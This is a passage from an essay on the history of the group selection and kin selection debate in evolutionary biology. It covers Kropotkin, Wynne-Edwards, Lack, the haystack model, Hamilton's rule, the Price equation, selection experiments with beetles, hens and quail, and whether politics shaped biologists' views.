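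Kropotkin thought the Russian zoologists agreed with Kessler because nearly all of them had been able to study animals in the empty regions of northern Asia and eastern Russia. He said it was impossible to study such regions "without being brought to the same ideas". Kessler himself does not fit this explanation well, because he had worked mostly on the birds of Ukraine and the fishes of the Black and Caspian seas, regions much milder than Siberia. He does not fit the political explanation well either, since he was a liberal who held much the same view of animals as the anarchist Kropotkin.

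### Russian objections to Malthus

Educated Russians had disliked Malthus since at least the 1840s, well before they read Darwin. Radicals thought his doctrine served the rich, while conservatives saw in it a cold English individualism that threatened the communal life of the Russian village. The socialist Alexander Herzen called the peasant commune the perfect antithesis of Malthus because it gave everyone a place at the table.

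When the *Origin* reached Russia, readers on both sides transferred these objections to Darwin. Nikolai Chernyshevsky, a leading radical, complained in 1873 that the "vileness of Malthusianism" had passed into Darwin's theory. In *The origin of the theory of the beneficial nature of the struggle* (1888), he attacked the idea that struggle improves a species, beginning with the question of whether the harmful is beneficial or harmful. The conservative Nikolai Danilevsky, an expert on fisheries, called Darwinian competition "a purely English doctrine". As evidence of national character, he remarked that English children box one against one, while Russians prefer to fight in groups.

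The Russian left and right both had political reasons to dislike Malthus, though different ones, so their agreement does not show that the landscape alone was responsible. Politics and landscape pushed Russian naturalists in the same direction. Language may also have contributed. Nicolosi notes that many Russians first read Darwin in a German translation that rendered "struggle" as *Kampf*, a word closer to combat, which made the theory seem more violent than it was.

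Neither influence can explain why some Russians chose cooperation in particular. The botanist Andrei Beketov rejected the Malthusian struggle and emphasised the direct influence of the environment on organisms. Another botanist, Sergei Korzhinsky, thought new forms arose by sudden jumps. Working in a cold, empty country may have led all these naturalists to doubt that crowding drives evolution, but it does not explain why they proposed different alternatives.

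The geographer David N. Livingstone compared readers of Darwin in St Petersburg with readers in Wellington, New Zealand, and Charleston, South Carolina. New Zealand was also thinly settled, yet its naturalists welcomed the idea of struggle. In lectures of 1868–69, the politician and botanist William Travers argued that Europeans would displace the Maori just as European rats and honeybees were displacing local species. This argument suited the settlers' politics, but the rats and bees were in fact spreading, so Travers could also see competition between species for himself. Once again, the place and the politics favoured the same view. In Charleston, the naturalist John McCrady rejected Darwin because a common ancestor for all humans contradicted his belief that the races were separate species. In his case, the influence of politics is much easier to see than any influence of the landscape.

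Historians have applied the same suspicion to Darwin. *Revolutions in the head* discusses Robert Young's argument, first presented in 1968, that Darwin developed natural selection within a wider controversy about human nature, religion and Malthus. Many biologists found this claim intolerable, according to the paper. Anyone who discounts Kropotkin's conclusions because of his surroundings should discount Darwin's to the same degree.

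Siberia may have shaped Kropotkin's politics as well as his biological ideas. Scientific American quotes him as saying that he "lost in Siberia" his faith in state discipline and was prepared to become an anarchist.

### Two northern naturalists

*Mutual Aid and Animal Dispersion* (Mark Borrello, 2004) compares Kropotkin with V. C. Wynne-Edwards, whose theory began the group selection controversies. Both men worked in the far north and emphasised groups over individuals, but Wynne-Edwards did not have similar politics, so the comparison helps separate the influence of place from that of politics. Borrello concluded that their experience as field naturalists was the most important reason for their emphasis on groups.

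Wynne-Edwards was not a revolutionary. He taught in Montreal, studied seabirds in the Canadian Arctic and the North Atlantic, and from 1946 held a royal chair at Aberdeen. On Arctic cliffs he noticed many fulmars, gull-like seabirds, that seemed to be adults but were not breeding. His career shows that a naturalist could arrive at a theory centred on the group without being an anarchist. Anarchism may still have influenced Kropotkin, since two people can reach similar conclusions for different reasons.

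Fieldwork in the north may have shaped how both Kropotkin and Wynne-Edwards thought about population, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Kropotkin thought weather usually killed northern animals before they could run short of food. Wynne-Edwards started from the Malthusian premise that animals would exhaust their food supply unless something restrained them.

Borrello's pair also agreed with each other about groups, and a fair test has to include northern naturalists who disagreed with them. David Lack, the Oxford ornithologist who became Wynne-Edwards's main opponent on birds, went on expeditions to Bear Island and East Greenland as a young man. He came home without a theory of group selection, though his visits were short and may have influenced him less than years in the north would have.

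### How Wynne-Edwards thought animals control their numbers

Wynne-Edwards set out his theory in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), a book that Synthetic Zero's *societies evolve* (2020) describes as one of two catalysts for rapid change in the study of social behaviour. He compared animals to fishing fleets. If every boat catches as much as it can, the stock collapses and everyone loses, so the fleets need an agreed limit. He thought animals had evolved the equivalent, in these steps:

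1. A population that eats without limit damages its food supply and then starves. Hunger comes too late to prevent this, so animals need an earlier signal.
2. They get the signal from social life. Gatherings such as flocks of starlings wheeling at dusk allow animals to sense how many others there are. Wynne-Edwards called these "epideictic displays", from a Greek word for presenting a sample.
3. Animals compete for territory or rank instead of competing directly for food. A limited area holds a limited number of territories, and animals that fail to get one usually do not breed.
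4. When numbers are high, more animals go without territories, and others delay breeding or produce fewer young. The population stops growing before it has ruined its food.
5. Populations without such restraint destroy their food and die out, and restrained populations take over the empty ground. This last step is group selection.

The fifth step is necessary because, as Wynne-Edwards understood restraint, an individual that shows it leaves fewer offspring. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (Histories of Ecology, 2012) finds no mechanism in his theory to stop unrestrained cheats from taking over.

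A naturalist could accept most of what Wynne-Edwards had seen and still reject his explanation. *The functions of communal displays* (1963), a reply in a Danish ornithological journal, accepted that the gatherings happen but objected to calling them "epideictic", because the word builds the theory into the description. Someone who records "an epideictic display", rather than 5,000 starlings flying in circles for twenty minutes, has already decided what the birds are doing. The paper suggested that displays might instead divide a species into more or less separate groups.

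### Red grouse on the Scottish moors

The red grouse was the subject of one of the best field tests of Wynne-Edwards's theory. The bird lives on open heather, feeds mainly on the shoots, and is easy to count with dogs. Landowners who were worried about poor shooting supported a study that began in Glen Esk in 1956, and Wynne-Edwards helped to set up the research group. David Jenkins, Adam Watson and their colleagues marked birds and mapped territories year after year.

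Researchers on the Scottish moors found that cock grouse claim territories in autumn. Grouse that fail to get one are pushed to the edges of the moor, and most of them die or leave before spring. The researchers then shot some of the territory owners. Other grouse soon moved into the gaps and many of them bred, so the birds without territories had been able to breed. In another experiment, they fertilised patches of heather, which improved the food, and the number of breeding grouse later rose.

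These results support the third and fourth steps of the theory, that territorial behaviour can keep the breeding population below the number of birds able to breed. They provide very little evidence about the fifth. In *Territorial Behavior and Population Regulation in Birds*, a review of the wider literature, Brown separated the claim that territories limit bird numbers from the further theory that territorial behaviour evolved because it limits them.

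A simpler explanation is that each grouse acts in its own interests. A cock that keeps rivals off good heather secures food for his mate and chicks. A bird that loses the contest gains nothing by trying to breed without heather or shelter, so it does best to stay alive and wait for a vacancy. On this account, the limit on numbers is a side effect. Both theories predict that waiting birds will take over empty territories, so the shooting experiment does little to distinguish them. It is strong evidence against a different claim, that grouse without territories are too sick to breed.

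### Lack's studies of clutch size

Clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays in one nest, was a better test. Many birds can lay more eggs than they usually do. Wynne-Edwards saw this as restraint, but Lack argued that birds lay the number that gives them the most surviving young. Parents can carry only so much food, so each extra chick leaves less for the others, and underfed chicks often die soon after leaving the nest. A bird that lays too many eggs may therefore have fewer descendants.

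In 1948 Lack published an analysis of starlings that Swiss ringers had marked in the nest. He counted how many people later found again at more than three months old:

| Young in the nest | Nestlings ringed | Share found again | Found again per 100 broods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,278 | 2.0% | 6.1 |
| 4 | 3,956 | 2.1% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 6,175 | 2.1% | 10.4 |
| 6 | 3,156 | 1.7% | 10.1 |
| 7 | 651 | 1.5% | 10.8 |
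| 8 | 120 | 0.8% | 6.7 |

The most common starling brood had five chicks. Parents with five young produced many more survivors than parents with three, but a sixth or seventh chick added almost nothing. If chicks in broods of seven had survived as well as those in broods of five, people would have found about 14.5 of them per 100 broods instead of 10.8. A starling that stops at five therefore gives up very few surviving young, and we can explain why it stops without assuming a benefit to the group.

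The samples from the larger broods are small. Only ten birds from broods of seven were found again, and one from broods of eight. People found 64 birds from broods of six to eight combined, compared with about 81 expected at the survival rate for broods of five. The shortfall is real but not overwhelming. Healthy parents with good territories may also lay more eggs, which would make large broods look safer than they would be for an average pair.

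An experiment avoids the second problem because the researcher decides which parents get extra chicks. At Oxford, Christopher Perrins added chicks to the nests of swifts, which normally raise two or three. Fewer young survived from broods of four than from broods of three, as Lack had predicted. If swifts had been limiting their broods for the good of the group, the parents should have been able to raise the extra chick.

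Later experiments on other species gave Lack less support. Many birds given extra chicks raised more young than usual, so they had been laying fewer eggs than they could manage that year. His supporters answered that a parent exhausted by a large brood may die sooner or breed less well the next year, and that selection acts on the number of young raised over a whole life. This is reasonable, and researchers can check it by following marked parents for several years. But if they do not, they can defend the individual explanation against almost any result by appealing to an unmeasured future harm to the parent, just as Wynne-Edwards's supporters can defend his by appealing to an unmeasured benefit to the group.

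Field workers could establish that grouse without territories fail to breed and that starlings usually stop at five eggs. They could sometimes measure what an individual loses by its apparent restraint. To test group selection, they would have needed to follow many separate populations, some restrained and some not, long enough to see which died out, and none of the grouse or clutch-size studies did that. Wynne-Edwards's critics therefore used mathematics to ask whether selection between groups could ever be strong enough to produce such restraint.

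## Models and laboratory experiments: group selection

*Animal Dispersion* gave opponents of group selection a definable position to argue against, according to *The rise, fall and resurrection of group selection* (2005). Between 1964 and 1966, they made their case almost entirely by reasoning.

### The haystack model

John Maynard Smith had made up his mind about Wynne-Edwards before he published his model. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled a long talk in Oxford with the zoologists David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain. All four agreed that Wynne-Edwards was interesting but wrong, and that a paper by the young William Hamilton on altruism among relatives was right. To distinguish the two ideas, they named Hamilton's "kin selection".

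The name and the model appeared together in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), a three-page paper in *Nature*. Maynard Smith imagined a species of mouse that lives only in haystacks:

1. A single fertilised female settles in each haystack. She has two copies of a gene that affects aggression and her mate has given her two more, so every haystack starts with four copies, each either docile or aggressive.
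2. Her descendants breed there for several generations. If even one of the four copies was aggressive, the aggressive gene replaces the docile one completely.
3. A haystack that started with four docile copies stays docile, and produces more mice than the others.
4. All the mice then leave, mate across the whole population and settle new haystacks.

The model captures the problem of altruism well, because docility benefits the haystack as a whole while aggression benefits the individual mouse. But the odds are heavily against docility. If half the genes in the population are docile and each haystack starts with four drawn at random, only one haystack in 16 starts with four docile copies. To keep the docile gene at one half, that haystack must produce as many mice as the other 15 combined. If a tenth of the genes are docile, only one haystack in 10,000 starts out wholly docile, and it must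 be about 1,100 times as productive as an aggressive one to keep the gene at that level.

David Sloan Wilson, a biologist at Binghamton University and a leading advocate of group selection, praised the model's design in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* but called its assumption of a complete takeover in step 2 "fatally biased". In 1987 he published a version in which altruists merely do worse than selfish members of their haystack, by an amount that depends on the costs and benefits. In an example from the next instalment of the series, the altruistic gene's share in a haystack falls from 25% to 8% over ten generations, but the haystack is then 40% more productive than a wholly selfish one. Wilson found that under these rules altruism can spread even when it starts out rare.

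Maynard Smith did not necessarily rig the model. Histories of Ecology points out that he listed the conditions he thought group selection needed and then built them in. Groups had to be isolated for a time, one or a few founders had to start them, and a group that ran out of food could not immediately take its neighbours'. His assumptions about how groups form favoured group selection, but his assumptions about what happens inside them worked strongly against it. It is stranger that, according to Wilson, nobody tried a milder assumption about what happens inside groups for more than twenty years. Political feeling could explain this neglect, but so could satisfaction with an answer that most of the field already believed.

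### Williams's argument from parsimony

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George Williams agreed that if a trait benefits the group at its members' expense, only selection between groups can explain it. But he argued that such traits do not exist, except in families.

Williams's main argument was parsimony, the principle that we should prefer the explanation that assumes less. Selection between individuals goes on in every species, so if it can explain a behaviour by itself, a biologist has no need to add selection between groups. Selection for fast individuals, for instance, can explain a herd of deer that seems designed to outrun wolves. As Williams put it, "a fleet herd of deer" is really just a herd of fleet deer, a remark that Pinker (2012) quotes with approval in *The False Allure of Group Selection*.

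Biologists needed the discipline of parsimony. A standard ecology textbook of 1949 had stated that living things survive better the more harmoniously they adjust to each other, without explaining what would stop a less harmonious individual from doing better still. But parsimony is only a starting point. In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (2008), David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson objected that no ecologist would decide whether predation or competition limits a species by asking which is simpler. Both are plausible, so ecologists have to measure them. In Bayesian terms, parsimony may justify low prior odds for group selection, but it does not supply a likelihood ratio.

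Williams proposed one real test of group selection, the ratio of females to males. In a well-mixed population, selection between individuals usually keeps the sexes about equal, because members of the rarer sex have more young on average. But a small isolated group grows faster if it has many daughters and only a few sons to fertilise them. Williams therefore argued that an excess of females would be evidence of group selection. Biologists later found many species with such an excess, and in the 1990s Williams moved back towards accepting selection at several levels. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was protecting a conclusion, because he had said in advance what evidence would count against him and changed his position after biologists found it.

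### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton expressed kin selection as an inequality. If an altruist gives up *c* offspring, the recipient gains *b*, and their relatedness is *r*, the gene for altruism spreads when *rb* > *c*. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the gene spreads if giving up one offspring allows a sibling to raise more than two extra.

The rule seemed to explain the extreme altruism of ants, bees and wasps. As a 2022 instalment of *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* explains, males in these insects develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes, so all of a male's daughters inherit the same genes from him. Full sisters therefore have a relatedness of three quarters, and a female may pass on more of her genes by raising sisters than daughters. The argument had two weaknesses. Termites also have sterile workers,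 although both sexes have two sets of genes. A female's relatedness to her brothers is only one quarter, so if a worker raises equal numbers of brothers and sisters, her average relatedness to them is one half, the same as to her own daughters.

### One example, counted three ways

A hypothetical population shows how kin selection and group selection can describe the same events. It consists of two groups of 100 members, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. If *p* is the proportion of altruists in a group, each selfish member leaves 2 + 3*p* offspring and each altruist leaves 0.5 fewer. All offspring are the same type as their parent.

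| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per selfish member | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.96 on average |
| Offspring per altruist | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.54 on average |
| Altruist offspring | 312 | 42 | 354 |
| All offspring | 400 | 250 | 650 |
| Altruist share afterwards | 78% | 16.8% | 54.5% |

The altruists' share falls within both groups, from 80% to 78% in one and from 20% to 16.8% in the other. But it rises from 50% to 54.5% in the whole population, because the group with more altruists produces 400 young and the other only 250.

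George Price, an American working in London, published an equation in 1970 that splits such a change into two parts. Let *W* be a group's average number of offspring per member, *w* the average for the whole population, and Δ*p* the change in the altruist share inside a group. For groups of equal size:

change in the altruist share = [covariance of *W* and *p*] / *w* + [average of *W* × Δ*p*] / *w*

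The first term is selection between groups. The groups average 4.0 and 2.5 offspring, and their altruist shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a covariance of 0.225. Dividing by the overall average of 3.25 offspring gives a rise of 6.9 percentage points. The second term is selection within groups. It is 4.0 × −0.02 in the first group and 2.5 × −0.032 in the second, which is −0.08 in both. Dividing −0.08 by 3.25 gives a fall of 2.5 points. The net rise, calculated before rounding, is 4.5 points, which matches the direct count.

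Hamilton's rule gives the same answer without comparing the groups' output. Each altruist gives up 0.5 offspring and adds 3 to its group, spread over the 100 members, so *c* is 0.5 and *b* is 3. Relatedness, *r*, is how much more often altruists live with altruists than selfish members do. Counting itself, the average altruist belongs to a group that is 68% altruist, while the average selfish member belongs to one that is 32% altruist, so *r* is 0.36. Then *rb* − *c* is 1.08 − 0.5, or 0.58, which is exactly how many more offspring the average altruist leaves than the average selfish member. Multiplying this by the variance of the trait, which is 0.25 when half the population has it, and dividing by the average number of offspring, 3.25, gives the change in the altruist share, which is again 4.5 points.

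The group members in the example don't have to be family, since a relatedness of 0.36 could arise because relatives live together, because altruists seek each other out, or by chance. But the groups do have to differ enough. With these costs and benefits, the altruist share stays constant at a relatedness of 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17, and groups with 70 and 30 altruists would fall just short of that. If the 650 young mixed completely and formed new groups that were each 54.5% altruist, relatedness would drop to zero and the altruist share would fall to 50.8% in one generation. If the original groups stayed apart forever, altruists would gradually disappear from both. The biological question is therefore how often real populations keep producing groups that differ enough for altruism to spread.

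Price's equation changed Hamilton's view of his own theory. He had regarded kin selection as an alternative to group selection, but in a passage quoted by ProSocial World (2022) he remembered telephoning Price to say that he now had "a far better understanding of group selection". In 1975 he used the equation to rework his theory. Altruists do worse than selfish members even within a group of relatives, but they spread because families with many altruists contribute more to the next generation. The haystack model can also be read as either kin selection or group selection, because each haystack is one family.

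Many biologists have since concluded that the two theories are equivalent. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in Oxford University Press's *Kin selection, group selection and altruism*, argued that they are equivalent only as mathematics, and that one may still describe the causes better. He took an example from Richard Dawkins, the best-known popular writer on the gene's role in evolution. Grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels in many places, so one group has succeeded where another failed. But this could be a side effect of individual grey squirrels doing better, rather than the result of any property of the group. Price's equation measures the statistical association between groups and their success, which exists whether or not a property of the group caused it.

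### Beetles, hens and quail

Michael Wade, an American biologist, carried out the first laboratory experiments on group selection in the 1970s. In the best known, published in 1976, he kept flour beetles in sets of 48 colonies, each started by 16 adults. After 37 days he counted the adults in every colony. In one set he used the largest colonies to start the next round, and in another he used the smallest. In a control set every colony started one successor, so selection could act only within colonies.

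The control colonies shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Selection within colonies evidently favoured beetles that did well at the expense of colony size. Even so, selection between colonies worked quickly in both directions, and differences in colony size reached 200% of the control average. Wade traced these differences partly to how many eggs the beetles laid, how fast they developed and how often they ate each other's young.

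Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. To address this problem, William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began an experiment in 1982 (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). He put hens with the same father in a cage together, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. For comparison, he kept an unselected line in single-hen cages.

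| Selected hens in shared cages | Early in the experiment | By the sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. By the sixth, the selected hens in shared cages had no higher a death rate than unselected hens living alone, 9.1% of which died in a year.

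In a later instalment of *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Wilson describes a second line, which Muir bred from the best layer in each cage. Wilson writes that after six generations this line had become "a nation of psychopaths" and its egg production had collapsed. Colleagues objected that the caged hens were sisters, so the result was really kin selection. Wilson replied that the hens were sisters in both lines, so kinship could not explain the difference. But Muir's 1996 summary mentions only the family-selected line and the unselected control. Muir later wrote that individual selection from the same stock had made survival worse, which supports the general contrast but not Wilson's claim that the hens in both lines were caged with their sisters.

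Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) addressed kinship more directly in a later experiment, *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. They housed quail 16 to a cage and bred them for weight at 43 days, counting any bird that died as weighing nothing. In one line all the birds in a cage had the same father, and in the other no two did. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the family cages, where mortality was 6.6%, and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, where mortality was 8.5%.

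The tenfold difference shows how much more effective group selection is when relatives live together, as both theories predict. But it doesn't measure the effect of kinship alone, because the two lines also differed in how strongly the researchers selected on groups. They chose breeders in both lines with a formula that takes account of a bird's relatives, and when those relatives shared a cage, the formula automatically gave weight to the cage's performance too.

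Microbes have provided a closer test of Wynne-Edwards's idea of restraint. Wilson and Wilson describe an experiment by Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006) with viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers grew the viruses in plates of 96 wells, and a robot moved samples from well to well. Fast-killing viruses beat slower ones inside a well but were more likely to run out of bacteria and die out. When the robot moved viruses only between certain wells, the slower ones won overall.

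### Why the experiments changed few minds

In 1997 Wilson organised a symposium on selection at several levels for the American Society of Naturalists, with Maynard Smith among the speakers. Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and reported that selection between groups had been effective in every one. According to Wilson, Goodnight expected the talk to make his career and was badly disappointed when it had almost no effect on most biologists' views.

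Wilson sees this as a failure of scientific standards, but the sceptics had a fair reply. Williams had claimed that group selection in nature is nearly always weaker than selection within groups, not that it was impossible. An experimenter who breeds only from the best cages makes selection between groups as strong as possible, so the hens should improve whether or not Williams was right about the wild. Their improvement is therefore almost no evidence for or against his claim.

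Some of the results deserve more weight. The early theorists expected groups with many founders to be nearly identical, which would leave selection between groups little to act on. Laboratory groups varied much more than that. In one experiment, Wilson and his student William Swenson added six grams from a thoroughly blended batch, containing millions of microbes, to each of several pots of sterilised soil. The pots soon developed differently, with mats of algae growing in some but not others. By repeatedly using soil from under the largest or the smallest plants to start the next set of pots, they produced soils that reliably grew larger or smaller plants. A sceptic of 1966 would not have predicted this, and it removes one reason for thinking that group selection must be weak.

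Wilson and Wilson cite field evidence from lions. Some lionesses lead the defence of the territory while others hang back, and researchers could find no advantage to the leaders within the pride. The Wilsons conclude that selection between prides is the most likely explanation. But failing to find an individual benefit is modest evidence that none exists, as the long argument over clutch sizes in birds had already shown.

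The Wilsons also give a less respectable reason for the experiments' lack of influence. They say they could name numerous colleagues whose papers and grant applications failed when they included the term "group selection" and succeeded after rewording. If so, reviewers were judging the label rather than the evidence. But the Wilsons do not identify the cases, and both were parties to the dispute.

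### The attack on kin selection

In 2010 Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, both mathematical biologists, and E. O. Wilson, once a firm defender of kin selection, attacked the theory in *Nature*. They wrote about eusociality, the way of life of ants and honeybees, in which most members of a colony give up breeding to help a few others breed. They argued that Hamilton's rule holds only under narrow conditions, and that ordinary selection on individuals followed by selection between colonies explains eusociality without it.

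They also criticized the argument from insect genetics. Some 70,000 known species of parasitic wasps and related insects have the genetic system that makes sisters unusually closely related, yet none is eusocial. This damaged the claim that the system had caused eusociality, though many supporters of kin selection had already abandoned that claim. It did much less damage to Hamilton's rule, in which relatedness is only one of three quantities. Wasps that are closely related to their sisters will not evolve to help them if the help is of little use.

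In a reply in *Nature*, 137 scientists said that the attack misunderstood the theory and ignored its successes, such as its predictions about how insects divide their effort between sons and daughters. The number of signatures shows that many specialists held this view, but their judgements were far from independent, because they had read many of the same papers and learned from many of the same teachers.

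Part of the disagreement was about which version of Hamilton's rule each side meant. *Kin selection and its critics* distinguishes a general version that is always true, an approximate version for weak selection, and a special version that needs further restrictive assumptions. In the general version, the costs and benefits are whatever averages make the rule hold in a given population, so it cannot fail, but by itself it predicts little. In a special version, the costs and benefits are fixed in advance, as in the example of the two groups, so the rule makes a definite prediction that can be wrong. For instance, if two altruists together achieve more than twice what one can, no single value of *b* fits both cases. Someone attacking a special version and someone defending the general one can therefore both be correct.

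The most useful reply came from Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller in 2015. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had supported their argument with a model in which relatedness seemed not to matter. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary geneticist at the University of Chicago, explained the objection in *The kin selection argument continues with those denying its importance holding firm* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), writing that only a model in which relatedness varies can show how important it is. The original model assumed high relatedness throughout. When Liao, Rong and Queller lowered it, eusociality became much harder to evolve. They found no fault with the original mathematics. Like Maynard Smith in 1964, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had done the algebra correctly but drawn a sweeping conclusion from one extreme assumption.

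Queller (2016) argued in *Kin Selection and Its Discontents* that many criticisms of kin selection depend on accidents in the history of the field. He claimed that kin selection explains much, but not all, of social evolution.

David Sloan Wilson welcomed E. O. Wilson's support for group selection but did not want it to replace kin selection. In ProSocial World (2012) he compared the two theories to languages. People who speak only one find the other confusing and unnecessary, while those who speak both switch as they please. He named Queller, from the other side, as someone who used both. Other advocates tried to show when groups stay different enough for restraint to evolve. In a computer simulation by Justin Werfel and Yaneer Bar-Yam (2004), creatures lived on a grid and could breed less when they sensed crowding, much as Wynne-Edwards had imagined. Those that ignored the signal outcompeted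 their neighbors, then used up the food in their patch and died. Because the young did not travel far, restrained creatures survived elsewhere on the grid.

Advocates of group selection now tend to think they have won. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (Wilson 2017) opens by quoting the judgement that many biologists who once treated the theories as rivals now regard them as equivalent. In *The Controversy over Multilevel Selection*, Turchin estimates that most evolutionary scientists consider selection at several levels either productive or "conceptually valid, but not important" because kin selection is a sufficient explanation. That majority includes people who disagree on nearly all the questions that mattered to Wynne-Edwards and Williams.

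### Charges of ideological appeal

Several critics of group selection suggested that people accept it because they find it comforting. Queller wrote in 2012 that it appeals partly because it seems to show that nature is less cruel than we feared, and added, "One can almost hear the Hallelujahs." Coyne, as quoted in Scientific American's *The Good Fight*, said that it attracts "those with a penchant for the religious and the spiritual". Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, complained that its advocates had drawn conservative moral lessons from it, such as respect for religion, patriotism and sacrifice for the group.

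These charges aren't very consistent with one another. Coyne's believer and Pinker's conservative might be the same person, but someone who longs for a kinder nature could as easily be a socialist. Group selection isn't an especially kind theory either, since in Darwin's version generous tribes spread by defeating other tribes. If people of such different outlooks can like the theory, we can infer little about someone's politics from their accepting it. Opponents of group selection can face political charges too, as when a reader commenting on Turchin's article called the "selfish gene" a gift to capitalism in its struggle with communism.

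The critics seem to have understood that such charges have no bearing on whether the theory is correct. Queller's case against Nowak and his colleagues depends on the 2015 models, which anyone can rerun. Pinker set the politics aside and argued that human groups do not copy themselves with random errors the way genes do. Rome, for example, conquered the ancient world by growing larger, not by producing copies of itself that outnumbered its rivals.

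Pinker also proposed a test. If selection between groups had shaped human nature, people should sacrifice themselves for their group deliberately, spontaneously and without reward. Otherwise, self-sacrifice should usually result from conscription, payment or manipulation. The test is not fully decisive, because an army that conscripts soldiers might also contain willing volunteers, and people may volunteer for reasons they learned from their culture. But researchers can observe the behaviour in question, whatever they feel about patriotism.

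The economist Herbert Gintis, who defended group selection against Pinker, replied that there is no liberal or conservative sociobiology, only good science. This is a good ideal, but it is no better as evidence than the accusation he was answering.

### Where politics had room

Politics had very little influence on the algebra. Anyone who accepts the numbers for the two groups must accept that altruists rise to 54.5%, and the errors that mattered most, in the haystack model and the 2010 model, were openly stated assumptions that opponents could change. Biologists have more freedom in choosing how to divide the result among causes. Frank (2013), in *VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, observes that a total effect can always be split into causes in more than one way, and that the choice reflects the "goals, interests, and biases" of those who make it. A biologist who cares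 about families will naturally look for *r*, while one who cares about communities will compare groups.

Politics had more room to influence the choice of default hypothesis. Williams told biologists to assume selection between individuals unless the evidence required something more. After decades of careless talk about the good of the species, it was reasonable to set a high standard of evidence for group selection. That standard became less reasonable after Wilson showed how much the haystack model's result depended on one assumption, and after experiments showed how much laboratory groups varied. To show that politics kept the standard high, one would need evidence that biologists applied it unevenly, for instance by demanding strict proof that group selection produced human generosity while accepting weak evidence that it produced war.

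Researchers had the most freedom in their choice of words. In the example, each altruist leaves half an offspring fewer than a selfish neighbour, so "altruist" seems right. But the same table shows that, averaged over both groups, altruists leave 3.54 offspring and selfish members 2.96, so a writer could equally say that altruism is in an animal's reproductive interest and call it a subtle form of selfishness. Even a gene for self-sacrifice is selfish in Dawkins's technical sense, because it spreads its own copies if *rb* exceeds *c*. Some writers went from describing reproduction to judging character. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an altruist, and watch a hypocrite bleed." Hypocrisy depends on motive, which offspring counts cannot reveal. Wilson made the same move in the other direction when he wrote of psychopathic hens and pictured docile mice leaving their haystacks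 singing "Kumbaya".

Hamilton's 1975 paper sets out the algebra of group selection and then, under the heading "Tribal Facies of Social Behaviour", draws conclusions about human beings. Histories of Ecology's *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011) recounts that the biologist Robert Trivers called the 1975 paper Hamilton's "fascist paper" to mock some anthropologists' shock at the part about tribes.

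## Biographies and surveys: whether politics predicted scientists' positions

Many people believe that left-wing biologists favoured cooperation and groups, while right-wing ones favoured competition and individuals. If biologists' politics had regularly determined their scientific positions, we should be able to predict one from the other. Historians can check this through individual biographies, and in the past twenty years researchers have also conducted surveys of hundreds of scientists.

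### The Chicago ecologists and their critic

The belief that politics predicted scientists' positions fits a group of ecologists who worked at the University of Chicago between the wars. Warder Clyde Allee, a devout Quaker and pacifist, studied how animals benefit from living close together. His colleague Alfred Emerson, a termite expert, thought of an insect colony as a kind of organism. Mitman (1992) argued in *The State of Nature* that they and their colleagues hoped their research would support a picture of human society as essentially cooperative. According to a synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's, Allee's studies could serve "to denounce the view that war is in our genes".

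Allee's pacifism seems to have influenced mainly his choice of question. In one well-known experiment, he put goldfish in water containing poisonous silver. Fish in groups lived longer than fish on their own, because together they gave off enough slime to remove much of the silver. Researchers can repeat this result whatever their views on war, and ecologists still use the term "Allee effect" for populations that do worse when they become too sparse. But goldfish that happen to clean each other's water are not making a sacrifice, so we can learn little from the experiment about altruism, and nothing about whether nations can live in peace.

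George Gaylord Simpson, a palaeontologist at the American Museum of Natural History, attacked this way of thinking in a November 1940 lecture, when Nazi Germany had conquered most of Europe. In *The role of the individual in evolution* (Simpson 1941), he argued that mutations arise in individuals and that individuals live, die and breed, so a species is only "a sum or collectivity of individuals". He allowed a few exceptions, such as the Portuguese man-of-war, a colony whose members are so specialised that the colony has become the individual. But a colony can become an individual only to the extent that its members lose their own individuality, and he saw no sign of that loss in vertebrates.

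Simpson's main target was Ralph Gerard, a Chicago physiologist close to Allee and Emerson. As Nyhart and Lidgard (2021) explain in *Revisiting George Gaylord Simpson's "The Role of the Individual in Evolution" (1941)*, Gerard regarded human societies as "epiorganisms" and thought evolution led towards ever closer integration, with members subordinate to the whole. Simpson replied that if this were true of people, citizens would become increasingly specialised and lose their freedom in the service of the state. Gerard thought good integration differed from totalitarianism, but Simpson thought the difference was illusory.

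Simpson was right that a society is not a body. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes and mostly cannot reproduce outside it, while citizens differ genetically and have their own children. But whether an idea is useful to dictators has no bearing on whether groups of animals compete. Simpson also drew a political conclusion, that free individuals in a democracy are the true source of human progress, and he headed his sections with lines from Walt Whitman. He objected to Gerard's step from biology to politics, then took a similar step in the opposite political direction. Nyhart and Lidgard see parallels between his views of society and of evolution, but do not claim that either caused the other.

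### Left-wing biologists who doubted group selection

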